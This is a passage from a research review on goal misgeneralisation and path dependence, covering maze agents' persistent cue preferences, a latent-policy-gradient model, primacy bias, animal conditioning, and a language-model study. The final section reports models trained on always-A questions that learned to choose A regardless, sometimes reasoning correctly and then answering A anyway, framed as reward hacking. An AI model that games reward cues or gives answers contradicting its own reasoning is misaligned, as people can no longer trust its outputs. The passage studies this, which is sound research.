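How the input presents each cue also had a large effect. In the main experiments, the researchers used six identical layers to show the position of the dish and only one to show the cheese, to create a slight bias towards the dish. When they gave the dish only one layer, ordinary training was fairly resistant to the wrong goal even with few separating mazes, and adding layers made it much more vulnerable. The extra layers contained no new information and left the reward unchanged, but they made the dish more available, as larger size did for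 cues in image classifiers. The 1% threshold for the dish is therefore partly due to the use of six layers.

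## What survives a second stage of training

The maze agents described so far each trained on a single goal. When training continues with a different goal, what an agent pursues afterwards may depend on the first goal as well as the last.

### High and low path dependence

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) describes two extremes of training. Under maximum path dependence, the final model depends strongly on which circuits (parts of the network that carry out particular computations) it learned early. These early circuits vary from run to run, and later training never deletes them. Under minimum path dependence, every run gives nearly the same result, the order of learning doesn't matter, and new circuits often replace old ones. Hebbar and Hubinger are mostly agnostic about which extreme is closer to the truth.

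Suppose an agent trains on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. If path dependence is low and new training replaces the old circuits, the agent should end up like one that trained only on the red cross. If path dependence is high, it should still prefer blue things or diamonds. Reversing the two stages is a separate test, because an agent that added each new preference to its old ones would keep those from the first stage but end up with the same preferences in either order.

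Hubinger gave evidence for both pictures in a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). For high path dependence, he cited McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT, which scored alike on ordinary sentences but very differently on unusual ones, and reinforcement learning set-ups that succeed in some runs and fail in others. For low path dependence, he cited grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic makes little real progress for a long time and then converges on an exact algorithm. He also cited Mingard and colleagues, who found that gradient descent and random weights that fit the data produce a given function with similar probability. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

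None of this evidence shows what happens when the goal changes. The copies of BERT vary between runs, but this doesn't show whether any copy would keep its behavior under new training. The failed reinforcement learning runs differ from the successful ones in skill, which is not evidence about goals. Grokking and the results of Mingard and colleagues concern a single task with fixed data.

Hebbar and Hubinger distinguish how well the middle of a run predicts its end from how well one run predicts another. They leave open whether more of one means less of the other. Both could be high if every run acquired the same preferences early and kept them.

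A commenter on a post about path dependence objected that some training procedures are probably highly path-dependent and others are not, so it makes more sense to ask about one procedure at a time. The commenter added that low path dependence is harder to establish than high path dependence. One test on which two models disagree shows that they differ, but researchers would have to compare them on practically all inputs to show that they are equivalent.

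### Twelve goals, one or two at a time

Brown and Young tested what happens when the goal changes. They trained agents in 8 × 8 mazes, generating a new maze for every episode and giving each square a 20% chance of being a wall. The goal was one of 12 objects, which came in three colours (red, blue or black) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring). An agent received +1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step that did not reach it.

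The researchers trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one on each of the eight red and black goals. They left out blue second goals because red and blue each use one colour channel, so the results should mirror those for red. This gave 12 one-stage and 96 two-stage agents. The first and second goals differ in both colour and shape for 48 of the two-stage agents, share either colour or shape for 40, and are identical for eight.

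The tests added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. That makes 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent ran 100 episodes with each pair, or 27,600 in total.

### One score per object

To summarise so many choices, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the probability that the agent chooses A over B is

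P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

Equal scores mean an even choice, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Reaching neither object counts as a third competitor, with its score fixed at zero. Suppose an agent reaches A in 60 episodes, B in 20 and neither in 20. A beats both B and "neither" by 60 to 20, and B ties with "neither", so A scores about 191 and B scores 0. The agent would usually run out of time before reaching an object with a negative score.

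Such scores can predict an agent's choices only if the choices are roughly consistent. If an agent preferred red crosses to blue rings, blue rings to green circles and green circles to red crosses, no set of scores would predict all three choices. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, with a standard error of 0.18 points. This average covers nearly 300 agents, including another 190 that they trained for a predictive model, with an unrewarded second object in some of the mazes.

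They excluded pairs in which the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 percentage points, since a near-tie has no clear winner to predict. But with 100 episodes, about 37% of pairs with no true preference would pass this filter by chance. Some of the remaining errors are probably sampling noise, so the figure may slightly understate the agents' consistency.

The result is informative because the reward never required consistent choices between unfamiliar objects. It shows that one ranking describes most of an agent's choices, but it doesn't explain the ranking. An agent that had trouble detecting black objects would consistently rank them last, and its scores would look just as coherent. The scores are also averaged over many mazes, so they could miss a dependence on layout like the one Mini and colleagues found in their cheese-seeking agent.

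### Crosses, diamonds and black objects

Brown and Young measured saliency by averaging an agent's scores over all objects of one colour or one shape. In the 12 one-stage agents, the shape of the training goal usually affected generalisation more than its colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest. These agents don't follow the rule Hubinger gave in his talk, that a network trained to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another always generalises by colour.

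Shape was not always the stronger cue, though. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. A general bias towards shape would not predict this difference. The strength of a cue seems to depend on the particular shape and colour, much as "colour" in the yellow line experiment turned out to depend on particular channels. One possible reason, which Brown and Young did not test, is that a filled diamond covers more pixels than a cross and so makes its colour more available, as larger objects did in Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues' image experiments.

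The average also includes four agents whose goal was black, the colour of the maze walls. These agents could not identify the goal by colour alone, so their training favoured shape. Colour was as reliable as shape only for the eight agents with red or blue goals. Black goals probably don't explain the whole result, since three of the four training shapes also rank above red and blue in a model that Brown and Young fitted to all their agents.

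### Preferences that outlast their reward

First-stage preferences survived the second stage. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross was drawn to crosses, but it also kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. An agent that trained only on the red cross did not have these preferences to the same degree.

For every colour or shape that appeared only in the first goal of a two-stage pipeline, Brown and Young compared the final agents with agents from pipelines that were identical except that another colour or shape took its place. The final score was much higher when the colour or shape had been part of the first goal, whether or not the two goals had anything in common. Agents trained on more colours and shapes also pursued more kinds of object.

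So the last goal these agents were trained on does not alone determine what they pursue. But the second stage did not test whether the old preference would withstand pressure to change. Each maze contained only the new goal, so an agent that still preferred blue diamonds never met one, and the preference never reduced its reward. A harder test would place the old goal in the second-stage mazes as an unrewarded distractor, so that each step of a detour towards it would reduce the agent's reward by 0.1. Brown and Young did train agents with distractors, but left those agents out of this analysis.

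### When the two goals share a cue

If both goals have the same colour or shape, the second stage strengthens the agent's preference for that shared cue, and the agent learns less about the other cue. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to prefer red more strongly, but valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. The same pattern appeared on average across the two-stage pipelines.

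The learning curves suggest why. Reward often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but in some pipelines it did not drop, because the new goal had a cue the agent already followed. PPO reinforces actions that turn out better than expected. An agent that already walks straight to red objects will reach a red cross, so few of its actions will turn out better than expected and it gets little training signal to learn about crosses. This resembles gradient starvation in classifiers, as Brown and Young note. It also resembles blocking in animal learning, where an animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone played with the light.

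This also explains why order matters when the goals share a cue. If the red diamond comes first, the agent learns to seek red and then learns little about crosses. If the red cross comes first, the agent learns a strong preference for crosses that persists through training on the red diamond. Brown and Young found that agents were often much less likely to value crosses when the cross was part of the second goal rather than the first.

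No strong effect of order appeared when the two goals shared no cue. In those pipelines, the agents behaved more as if they had added one set of preferences to another. The evidence is limited because a pipeline can be reversed only if both goals are red or black, which leaves just 28 pairs of goals, each pipeline with a single agent. Of these pairs, 16 share a cue and only 12 do not, so a moderate effect among the 12 could easily go unnoticed.

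### Two maze studies with opposite results

Brown and Young cite Ritter and colleagues and Feinman and Lake in support of their explanation, a shape bias in convolutional networks. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek also used a convolutional network, and most of their agents chose the yellow gem over the red line, so a bias common to all such networks can't explain why the results differ. The studies differed in many other ways:

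| | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|
| Network design | IMPALA | NatureCNN |
| Maze | 5 × 5, no dead ends | 8 × 8, randomly placed walls |
| Agent's image | 64 × 64 pixels | 128 × 128 pixels |
| Training goals | Yellow, red or white line | 12 coloured shapes |
| Channels at full strength in the goal | One to three | One for red and blue, none for black |
| Background | Textured, black or grey | Black walls on a floor of another colour |
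| Agents per set-up | 100 or 512 | 1 |

Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested only lines and gems, and that choice alone could matter. Brown and Young's results for crosses and diamonds show that findings can depend heavily on which shapes an experiment includes.

The floor's color could matter too. On a black background, a red object and a blue one have no channel in common. Brown and Young's floor can't be black, because their agents learned to find black goals on it. If it is white, all three channels are at full strength, so a red cross appears only as a dark cross in the green and blue channels, and a blue cross only as a dark cross in the red and green ones. The two crosses are then identical in the green channel.

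An agent that found its red cross through the green channel would then go to a blue cross just as readily, and the experimenter would record a preference for shape. The yellow gem produced the reverse effect, because a shared channel made two objects of different shape look alike in colour. An agent that relied on the blue channel would not detect a blue cross at all, and would seem to favour colour more. Researchers could test this explanation by changing the floor's colour. If shape then lost its advantage, the disagreement between the studies would come from the rendering and not the networks.

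### How far many pipelines replace many seeds

Brown and Young rely on symmetries among pipelines instead of repeated seeds, which helps somewhat. Since red and blue each use one channel, training one agent on a red cross and another on a blue cross is almost like running the same experiment twice. If the two agents' preferences mirror each other, the result probably doesn't depend on one lucky seed.

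This gives little replication for saliency. Each shape appears in the goals of three one-stage agents, and each colour in four. The contrast between the red cross and the red diamond compares just two networks. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments, a new seed alone could change which of two lines an agent preferred, so a difference between two of Brown and Young's agents could be due to chance rather than their goals.

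The 96 second-stage agents provide less independent evidence than 96 independently trained agents would, because they started as copies of only 12 first-stage networks. If the network trained on the red cross was unusual, all eight of its copies started out unusual in the same way.

The result on persistence is more secure. Pipelines that differ only in the first goal have very different average scores across several colours and shapes, and one unusual network could hardly produce that difference. But these are averages, so they can't show that every seed would behave this way.

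### Primacy bias

Early training has lasting effects in other settings as well. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) define one such effect, primacy bias, as a tendency to overfit early experiences in a way that damages later learning.

An experiment demonstrated this with a simulated four-legged robot that had to learn to run. The training algorithm stored the agent's experience and reused it for many updates. In one condition, the algorithm collected only 100 data points, updated the agent 100,000 times on them, and then resumed normal training. The agent never recovered, even after almost a million new steps.

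In another experiment, an agent that received nine updates per step performed poorly. A new network with random weights learned quickly from the same agent's stored experience. This suggests the data were good enough, but the old network could no longer learn from them.

As a remedy, the researchers periodically reset part of the network to random values while keeping the stored experience. For one algorithm, resetting only the last of five layers raised the average score on 26 Atari games from 0.38 to 0.48, with 20 seeds per game and non-overlapping confidence intervals.

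Brown and Young describe their findings as consistent with this work, but the effects differ. Primacy bias makes an agent worse at its current task, whereas Brown and Young's agents usually mastered the second goal quickly while keeping their old preferences. The algorithms also differ, since PPO discards experience soon after using it, while Nikishin and colleagues studied algorithms that keep reusing early data. The weak learning about a second cue is a closer parallel, but even that does not reduce the agent's reward in training.

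The explanation of primacy bias has also changed since 2022. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that researchers now focus less on early overfitting and more on causes they can measure inside the network, such as units that no longer respond or weights that have grown too large. *AltNet* (2025) treats primacy bias as one form of plasticity loss, the gradual decline of a network's ability to adapt, and says that its precise cause remains unknown.

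Similar effects appear when the data change between stages. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) found that early data lastingly impaired how well models fitted later data, in models of up to about a billion parameters. Larger models were more robust, and the paper proposes mixing some of the later data into early training as a remedy. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) applies the idea to pre-training followed by reinforcement learning, where a model that starts with poor representations of rare classes may keep neglecting them. Both papers concern what a model fails to learn, so they don't show whether larger models would also lose an old preference more easily.

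### Whether training forgets its starting point

A second stage starts from the weights the first stage produced, just as the first starts from random ones. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) asked how long the starting weights matter. They trained image classifiers from random weights of 25 different sizes and measured how much final test accuracy depended on that size.

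The effect of the initial weights depended on the training method. With plain stochastic gradient descent at a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, accuracy fell from 85.0% for the smallest initial weights to 58.6% for the largest, although every network classified more than 99.5% of its training images correctly. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data barely changed the gap. With Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight, the gap was 4.3 points. Standard, well-tuned gradient descent, with a higher learning rate and weight decay (which steadily shrinks all weights towards zero), eliminated the gap.

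Das and colleagues illustrate the cause with a model that has two weights, a and b, and the error (abx − y)². Fitting the data fixes the product ab but not the individual weights. If training follows the gradient in very small steps, then

da/dt = −2(abx − y)bx and db/dt = −2(abx − y)ax,

so a² − b² never changes. Suppose that the data require ab = 2. Training from a = b = 1 ends with both weights at about 1.41, while training from a = 3 and b = 0 ends near 3.07 and 0.65. Both models fit perfectly, and both still carry a trace of where they started. Weight decay of strength λ shrinks a² − b² in proportion to e^(−2λt), so the trace fades even though the data never required it to.

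In Brown and Young's second stage, the reward similarly determines how the agent should respond to a red cross but not to a blue diamond. The old preference can therefore remain unless something else changes the response to the blue diamond. Brown and Young's list of training settings doesn't include weight decay, which is one of the things that made the classifiers forget.

The comparison is limited because Das and colleagues averaged over ten seeds at each weight size, so networks from different seeds could still follow different cues even where the average shows no memory. They also measured accuracy on ordinary test images and ran no conflict tests. Forgetting the size of the initial weights differs from forgetting something the network has learned. Adam largely erased the effect of weight size in the classifiers. It is the default optimizer in the software library that Brown and Young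 used, yet their agents' first-stage preferences survived.

Brown and Young, citing grokking, suggest that much longer training might make both saliency and earlier preferences less important. The classifiers trained for 5,000 passes give reason to doubt this, because extra time alone did not make them forget. Running the second stage for several lengths of time, with and without weight decay, would show whether training time or weight decay matters for goals.

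## Predicting preferences from the order of training

If early preferences survive later training in a regular way, an agent's choices should be predictable from the goals it trained on and their order, without running the agent. Brown and Young propose a method for this called latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's network of 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how each stage of training would change them. The numbers are latent, meaning they are not directly observed. They change by policy gradient steps, which are small adjustments in the direction that most increases a training objective.

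### From cues to choices

The test objects had ten cues between them, four colours and six shapes. In the model, each cue has a value, and an object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. If a maze contains objects A and B, with values v_A and v_B, the probability that the agent reaches A first is

P(A) = e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1).

This conversion of values into probabilities is a softmax. The 1 represents reaching neither object, an outcome with value zero. The values are the same kind of score as the Elo scores that summarised each agent's choices, but on a different scale, with one unit of value equal to about 174 Elo points. The model calculates them from the training pipeline alone, whereas the Elo scores required testing the agent first.

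The ten latent numbers form a vector w. A 10 × 10 table called the saliency matrix, S, converts them into cue values. Let φ be a list with a 1 for each cue that an object has and a 0 for every other cue. The object's value is then

v = φ · Sw.

S determines how quickly each cue gains value in training and how much training on one cue changes the value of another. All agents share the same S, so the pipeline affects the prediction only through w.

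### Each stage as a projection

Suppose that an agent trains on a goal whose current value is v. With no other object in the maze, it reaches the goal with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). The model changes w to increase

J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The first term grows as the agent reaches the goal more often. The second is an entropy term, weighted by the constant τ. It is largest when p is one half and keeps the goal's value from growing without limit.

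The direction of steepest increase in J is

∇J = (1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ,

where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged. The three factors come from the chain rule: J changes with p at the rate 1 − τv, p changes with v at the rate p(1 − p), and v changes with w in the direction Sᵀφ. The first factor reaches zero when v = 1/τ, so learning stops there. The second affects only the speed. The direction Sᵀφ stays the same throughout the stage, so w moves along a straight line and ends at

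w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − v_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ,

where ‖Sᵀφ‖² is the squared length of Sᵀφ.

The settings of w that give the goal a value of 1/τ form a nine-dimensional plane, because w has ten numbers. Sᵀφ is perpendicular to that plane, so the stage projects w onto it, which means it moves w to the nearest point on the plane. A second stage then projects w onto the plane for the second goal.

Old preferences persist in this model because each stage fixes only the value of its own goal and moves w no further than necessary. The model also implies that order matters only for some pairs of goals. If the two goals' directions are perpendicular, the second projection doesn't change the first goal's value, and reversing the stages gives the same final w. On a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction, the published S gives about −0.03 for a red cross and a black diamond,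 and 0.35 for a red cross and a red diamond. This fits the experiments, where order had a strong effect only when the goals shared a cue.

### A worked example

Multiplying S by Sᵀ gives a table of how much training on one cue changes the value of another. These are the entries for three of the cues:

| | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.516 | −0.414 | 0.352 |
| Cross | −0.414 | 8.882 | −0.792 |
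| Diamond | 0.352 | −0.792 | 3.500 |

The diagonal entries measure saliency in the model. Suppose w starts at 0 and the goal is a red cross. The squared length of Sᵀφ is 4.516 + 8.882 − 2 × 0.414 = 12.570. Red receives (4.516 − 0.414)/12.570 of the goal's value, or 33%, and the cross receives 67%. Brown and Young obtained τ = 0.698, so the goal's final value is 1/0.698, or 1.43, with 0.47 from red and 0.97 from cross.

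The next table applies the same arithmetic to other pipelines. Its figures are calculated from the published SSᵀ, not measured in agents, and assume that w starts at 0 and every stage converges fully.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

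Compared with training on the red cross alone, training on the red diamond first more than doubles the final value of red and cuts the value of the cross by almost two thirds. The diamond keeps nearly all the value it gained in the first stage. The real agents showed the same strengthening of red, inhibition of the cross and persistence of the diamond. Inhibition occurs because a red cross already has a value of 0.60 when the second stage begins, so training needs to add only 0.83 instead of 1.43, and a third of that goes to red. If the red cross comes first, the cross keeps a value of 0.82.

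In this example, after training on the red diamond and then the red cross, the red diamond has a total value of 1.67 and the red cross only 1.43. In a maze with both, the model predicts that the agent will reach the diamond first 51% of the time and the cross 40%, even though the cross was its most recent goal. The second stage raised the value of red, which both objects share, and hardly lowered the value of diamonds. Brown and Young tested every agent on every pair of objects, so this prediction could be checked against their data.

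The model also accounts for the difference between the agents trained only on a red diamond and those trained only on a red cross, because red is more salient than the diamond but less salient than the cross.

In the fitted model, each latent number starts at −0.372 instead of 0, which makes most objects slightly unattractive before training. Training on the red cross alone gives −0.19 for red and 1.63 for cross. Training on the red diamond and then the red cross gives 1.15 for red, 0.28 for cross and 0.71 for diamond. The effects have the same directions as before, but inhibition is stronger.

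### How well the predictions fit

Brown and Young fitted 57 parameters (55 in S, plus τ and the starting value) to the choices of 298 agents on 276 pairs of objects. They measured error as the KL divergence between the predicted and observed probabilities, which is zero for a perfect match. They also fitted several simplified versions for comparison. For the last column of the table, they fitted each version only to agents from one-stage pipelines, then predicted the choices of the two-stage agents.

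| Version | Loss, all pipelines | Loss, one stage to two |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Order ignored | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| No effects between cues | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Uniform guess | 0.368 | 0.378 |

On average, an agent's history matters much more than the order of its stages. Ignoring the first stage raises the loss by 0.053, while ignoring order raises it by 0.002. Order changes only some of an agent's choices even when goals share a cue, and the average includes agents trained in a single stage, for which order has no meaning.

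Order appears to matter somewhat more in the last column. With only one stage, the full model, the version without order and the version without history make the same predictions, so fitting them to one-stage pipelines should give them essentially the same S. Their losses on two-stage agents then differ only because they treat the stages differently. Ignoring order raises the loss by 0.017, about a fifth of the increase from ignoring the first stage. When the researchers fitted the versions to all pipelines, adjusting S could partly make up for leaving out order.

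The transfer from one stage to two is impressive, but it doesn't test S on independent agents, because each two-stage agent began as a copy of an agent used to fit S. S could fit a quirk of one network and then correctly predict it in the copies. Cross-validation, which held out a quarter of the pipelines at a time, has a similar weakness, because a held-out agent usually has siblings among the agents used for fitting. Neither test shows how well the model would predict the preferences of agents trained from a new seed.

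The model also predicts which object an agent reaches more often. It is right 87.7% of the time with the "neither object" outcome included, and 79.0% when Brown and Young remove that outcome and rescale the other two. Both figures exclude near-ties, using the same 10-point threshold as before. Removing the outcome changes which pairs count as near-ties, but it can't change which object the model picks.

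Suppose an agent reaches A in 6 of 100 episodes, B in 3 and neither in 91. The first figure excludes this pair because the shares differ by only 3 percentage points. Rescaling changes the shares to 67% and 33%, so the second figure includes it. The second figure, which is lower, therefore covers more pairs in which the agent rarely reached either object. It is probably also the fairer comparison with the 89.7% achieved by Elo scores fitted to each agent, because the other errors reported for those scores appear to use the rescaled data.

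### Blocking and overshadowing in rats

The model closely resembles a theory of conditioning that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972. Conditioning is the process by which an animal learns to expect an outcome, such as food or a shock, after a signal. In *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, Siegel and Allan (1996) rank the theory among the most influential models in experimental psychology.

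One of the findings behind the theory came from experiments that Kamin (1967) describes in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*. He trained rats to press a bar for food, then exposed them to a light, a noise or both, usually for three minutes, followed by a brief electric shock. A rat that expects a shock presses the bar less. Kamin divided the number of presses during the signal by the number during the signal and the three minutes before it combined. A ratio of 0.50 means that the signal had no effect, and 0 means that the rat stopped pressing. After training, he tested each group with the light alone:

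| Training | Median ratio for the light |
|---|---|
| Light and noise together, 8 trials | 0.05 |
| Noise, 16 trials, then both, 8 trials | 0.45 |
| Both, 8 trials, then noise, 16 trials | 0.25 |
| Noise alone, 24 trials | 0.44 |

Rats that already feared the noise learned almost nothing about the light, even though a shock followed it eight times. They reacted to the light about as little as rats that had never been shocked after it. The same trials in the opposite order produced more fear of the light, so the amount of training alone can't explain this result, known as the blocking effect.

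In overshadowing, one signal suppresses learning about another without any earlier training. When Kamin paired the light with a much quieter noise from the start, the rats strongly feared the light (0.03) but hardly feared the noise (0.42).

Rescorla and Wagner explain both effects with one equation. If V_i is the strength of signal i, each trial changes it by

ΔV_i = α_i β(λ − ΣV),

where ΣV is the combined strength of all the signals present, λ is the most that the outcome can support, α_i is the signal's salience and β is a learning rate. Once the noise fully predicts the shock, ΣV equals λ and there is nothing left for the light to gain. When both signals are new, the more salient one gains strength faster and takes most of λ. A recent review, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, likewise attributes the theory's account of overshadowing to its salience terms.

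Without effects between different cues, latent policy gradients reach the same endpoints as this equation, with 1/τ in place of λ and the diagonal of SSᵀ in place of the saliences. Red can block learning about crosses, as the noise blocked learning about the light. The block is only partial in the worked example because training on a red diamond divides the value between red and diamond, so red alone has less than the full 1.43. In Kamin's *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, the rats also showed a partial block, with a ratio of 0.26, after only four earlier trials with the noise.

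The animal evidence is not entirely consistent. *Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning in an Insect* notes that some researchers have had difficulty replicating blocking in rats.

Another of the theory's predictions would be a harder test of the maze model. Suppose an animal learns separately that each of two signals predicts an outcome, and then meets both signals together before that same outcome. Their combined strength exceeds λ, so both should weaken even though the outcome still follows. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* reports that Rescorla observed this effect, which is called overexpectation.

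The maze model similarly predicts that an agent trained on a red diamond and then a black cross will give a red cross a value of 1.84, using the published SSᵀ and starting from 0. A third stage with the red cross as the goal would lower that value to 1.43, so the agent would become less inclined to pursue red crosses while being rewarded for reaching them. This seems doubtful for PPO, because little in its training would weaken behaviour that already earns full reward. Brown and Young didn't train agents in three stages, so their results don't show whether this happens.

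### Additive values and cues named in advance

In the model, an object's value is the sum of its cue values. To estimate how much this assumption raises the loss, Brown and Young fitted scores directly to each agent's choices. Fitting a separate score for every object gave a loss of 0.092, while fitting a score for every cue and adding them gave 0.125, so additivity raises the loss by about 0.033. Predicting the cue values from the pipeline instead of fitting them to the agent adds another 0.027, which brings the loss to the full model's 0.151.

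The first kind of error would increase if an agent valued red crosses far more than its separate attractions to red things and to crosses would suggest. Brown and Young tried a version with extra values for combinations of cues. Its loss was 0.161, compared with 0.177 for the version without combinations or effects between cues. They left effects between cues out of both versions to limit the number of parameters, so they never tested the two additions together.

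Part of the second loss may be due to chance in training. The model makes the same prediction for every agent from a given pipeline, whatever its seed. With one agent per pipeline, we can't distinguish variation between seeds from error in the model.

The researchers also have to name the cues in advance. "Yellow" would have been a misleading name for the yellow line agents, because some relied on green and others on red. Effects between cues in S could represent the overlap between yellow and red, but a single S shared by all agents could not represent this difference between them.

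Brown and Young found that using more than eight latent numbers did not improve the fit. The design of the experiment is enough to explain this, so it need not mean that the agents' preferences are fairly simple. The vector w starts from one fixed point and moves only in directions set by the objects in training. Those objects had four colours (including green, which appeared only on distractors) and four shapes, so w can vary in at most eight dimensions.

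### A bias of the network or of the drawings

Brown and Young interpret SSᵀ as a measure of how similar objects are "as judged by the policy network architecture". But they used only one architecture and one set of drawings, so S combines the effects of both. Each object fits in a 16 × 16 pixel square, and a cross may simply be easier to detect at that size than a diamond. Black has a saliency of only 1.6, possibly because the maze walls are also black. With red walls, red might have the low saliency.

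Red and blue should be interchangeable, and their saliencies differ by only 0.3 (4.5 and 4.8), compared with 5.4 for cross and diamond. This suggests that the fit captures more than noise. However, because the red and blue objects had the same shapes, this check can't show whether differences in saliency come from the network or from how the shapes were drawn.

Comparing the saliencies of colours and shapes also raises a mathematical problem. Every object has exactly one colour and one shape, so raising every colour's value and lowering every shape's value by the same amount leaves all objects' values unchanged. Similarly, if we add 1 to the last number in each colour's row of S and subtract 1 from the last number in each shape's row, every prediction stays the same. But red's saliency rises from 4.5 to 5.9 and the ring's falls from 6.1 to 2.2, which reverses their order.

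The saliencies in SSᵀ alone therefore can't establish that shape is a stronger cue than colour. The average Elo scores for each colour and shape avoid this problem because they come directly from choices between whole objects, so they are better evidence that shape usually guided these agents more strongly.

Saliency may also depend on the conditions of training. When Kamin used a much stronger shock, the light no longer overshadowed the quiet noise, and either signal, presented alone, almost completely suppressed bar pressing. He concluded that the signals' relative intensity alone could not explain overshadowing. In the mazes, the size of the reward or the length of training might similarly change how much agents learn about a weaker cue.

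Researchers could separate these influences by training new agents with thinner crosses, red walls or another architecture, using several seeds for each, and comparing the predicted values of whole objects. If the advantage of crosses disappeared when the lines became thinner, it would come largely from how the objects were drawn. If it remained with the new drawings but disappeared with another architecture, the network would be the more likely source. Researchers could also replace the names of the cues with measurements, such as the number of pixels an object occupies in each colour channel, and test whether the model can then predict choices between objects drawn in a new way.

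## Cue preferences in language models

A language model has usually trained on a vast amount of text before an experiment begins, whereas a maze agent starts from random weights and sees only objects that the experimenter has drawn. The cues a language model could follow include the position of an answer, the wording of a prompt and what it has learned about how graders score its work. With a language model, it is therefore harder to list the possible cues and to find out where a preference came from.

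### When the correct answer is always A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a text version of the experiment in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. They turned school mathematics problems into questions with four options and put the correct answer at A in all 1,266 training questions. Choosing A without solving the problem therefore earned the same reward as solving it. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same questions with the options shuffled. They then tested every model on 135 new questions, with the correct answer in a random position.

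The study covered ten models from three families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and up to three seeds each. Many came to choose A almost every time. After training on shuffled options, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B chose A in 26% of test questions and had an accuracy of 82%. After training on the always-A set, it chose A in 94% of them and had an accuracy of 31%, not far above the roughly 25% that a model would get by always choosing A.

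Alibaba's larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy and did not develop a strong preference for A. Size alone can't explain this, since Llama 3.1 8B is bigger than most of the models in the study. The training algorithm, GRPO, may explain it, though Mishra and colleagues did not test this. GRPO samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a model already solves nearly every problem, its answers all earn about the same reward, so training has little to reinforce. This would resemble the blocking seen in the two-stage maze agents.

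By the end of training, the models had to write out their reasoning before choosing a letter, but the reward depended only on the letter and the format. Some models reasoned correctly and then chose A anyway. In one example, a model worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another, which was option D, but answered A. Mishra and colleagues call this reasoning-answer decoupling. To measure it, they compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, and separately had a second language model judge whether the reasoning supported the correct solution. The table shows the judge's figures as average shares of all test questions. The last column covers models that trained on always-A questions and then on shuffled ones.

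| Model | Shuffled training | Always-A training | Always-A, then shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11% | 43% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6% | 66% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 29% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 31% | 27% | 29% |

A model that always chose A would still be right about a quarter of the time, so its decoupling rate could not exceed about 75%. Qwen2.5 3B came close to that limit by the judge's count but reached only 19% on the numeric check, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The judge also found decoupling in about 30% of Gemma 3 1B's answers regardless of training, so in weak models the measure must reflect something other than a preference for A.

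The order of training may have contributed to the decoupling. The models first learned to give only a letter, then a letter followed by reasoning, and only in the last stage to reason before giving the letter. They could have learned to choose A before there was any reasoning to contradict it.

Mishra and colleagues describe their result as goal misgeneralisation. It fits Shah and colleagues' definition, since the behaviour can be read as performing the task "choose A" well. But choosing a letter takes almost no skill, unlike running past enemies to the end of a level, so calling the behaviour a goal adds little to calling it a habit. The habit could also be a response to the label, the position or both, because the correct option was always labelled A and listed first. Listing the options in reverse order, with D at the top, would separate the two cues.

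The habit of choosing A carried over to other subjects. On 50 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A 77% of the time after always-A training and 27% after shuffled training. The researchers also asked models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. Qwen2.5 1.5B chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when that option was A and never when it was B, so a test that always listed killing as A might have been misread as showing a preference for murder.

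To test whether the habit was reversible, Mishra and colleagues trained the always-A models for another 200 steps with shuffled options. Choosing A was now wrong about three times in four, which made this a harder test of persistence than the maze agents' second stage, where the old preference never reduced their reward. On the mathematics questions, some models returned nearly to normal, while others still chose A too often.

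The habit sometimes did not weaken outside mathematics. After the extra training, two of the Qwen2.5 1.5B seeds still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions, at least as often as any seed of that model had before. With only 50 questions, a rise of a few points means little, but neither seed showed any sign of a decline.

### Changing what a model believes

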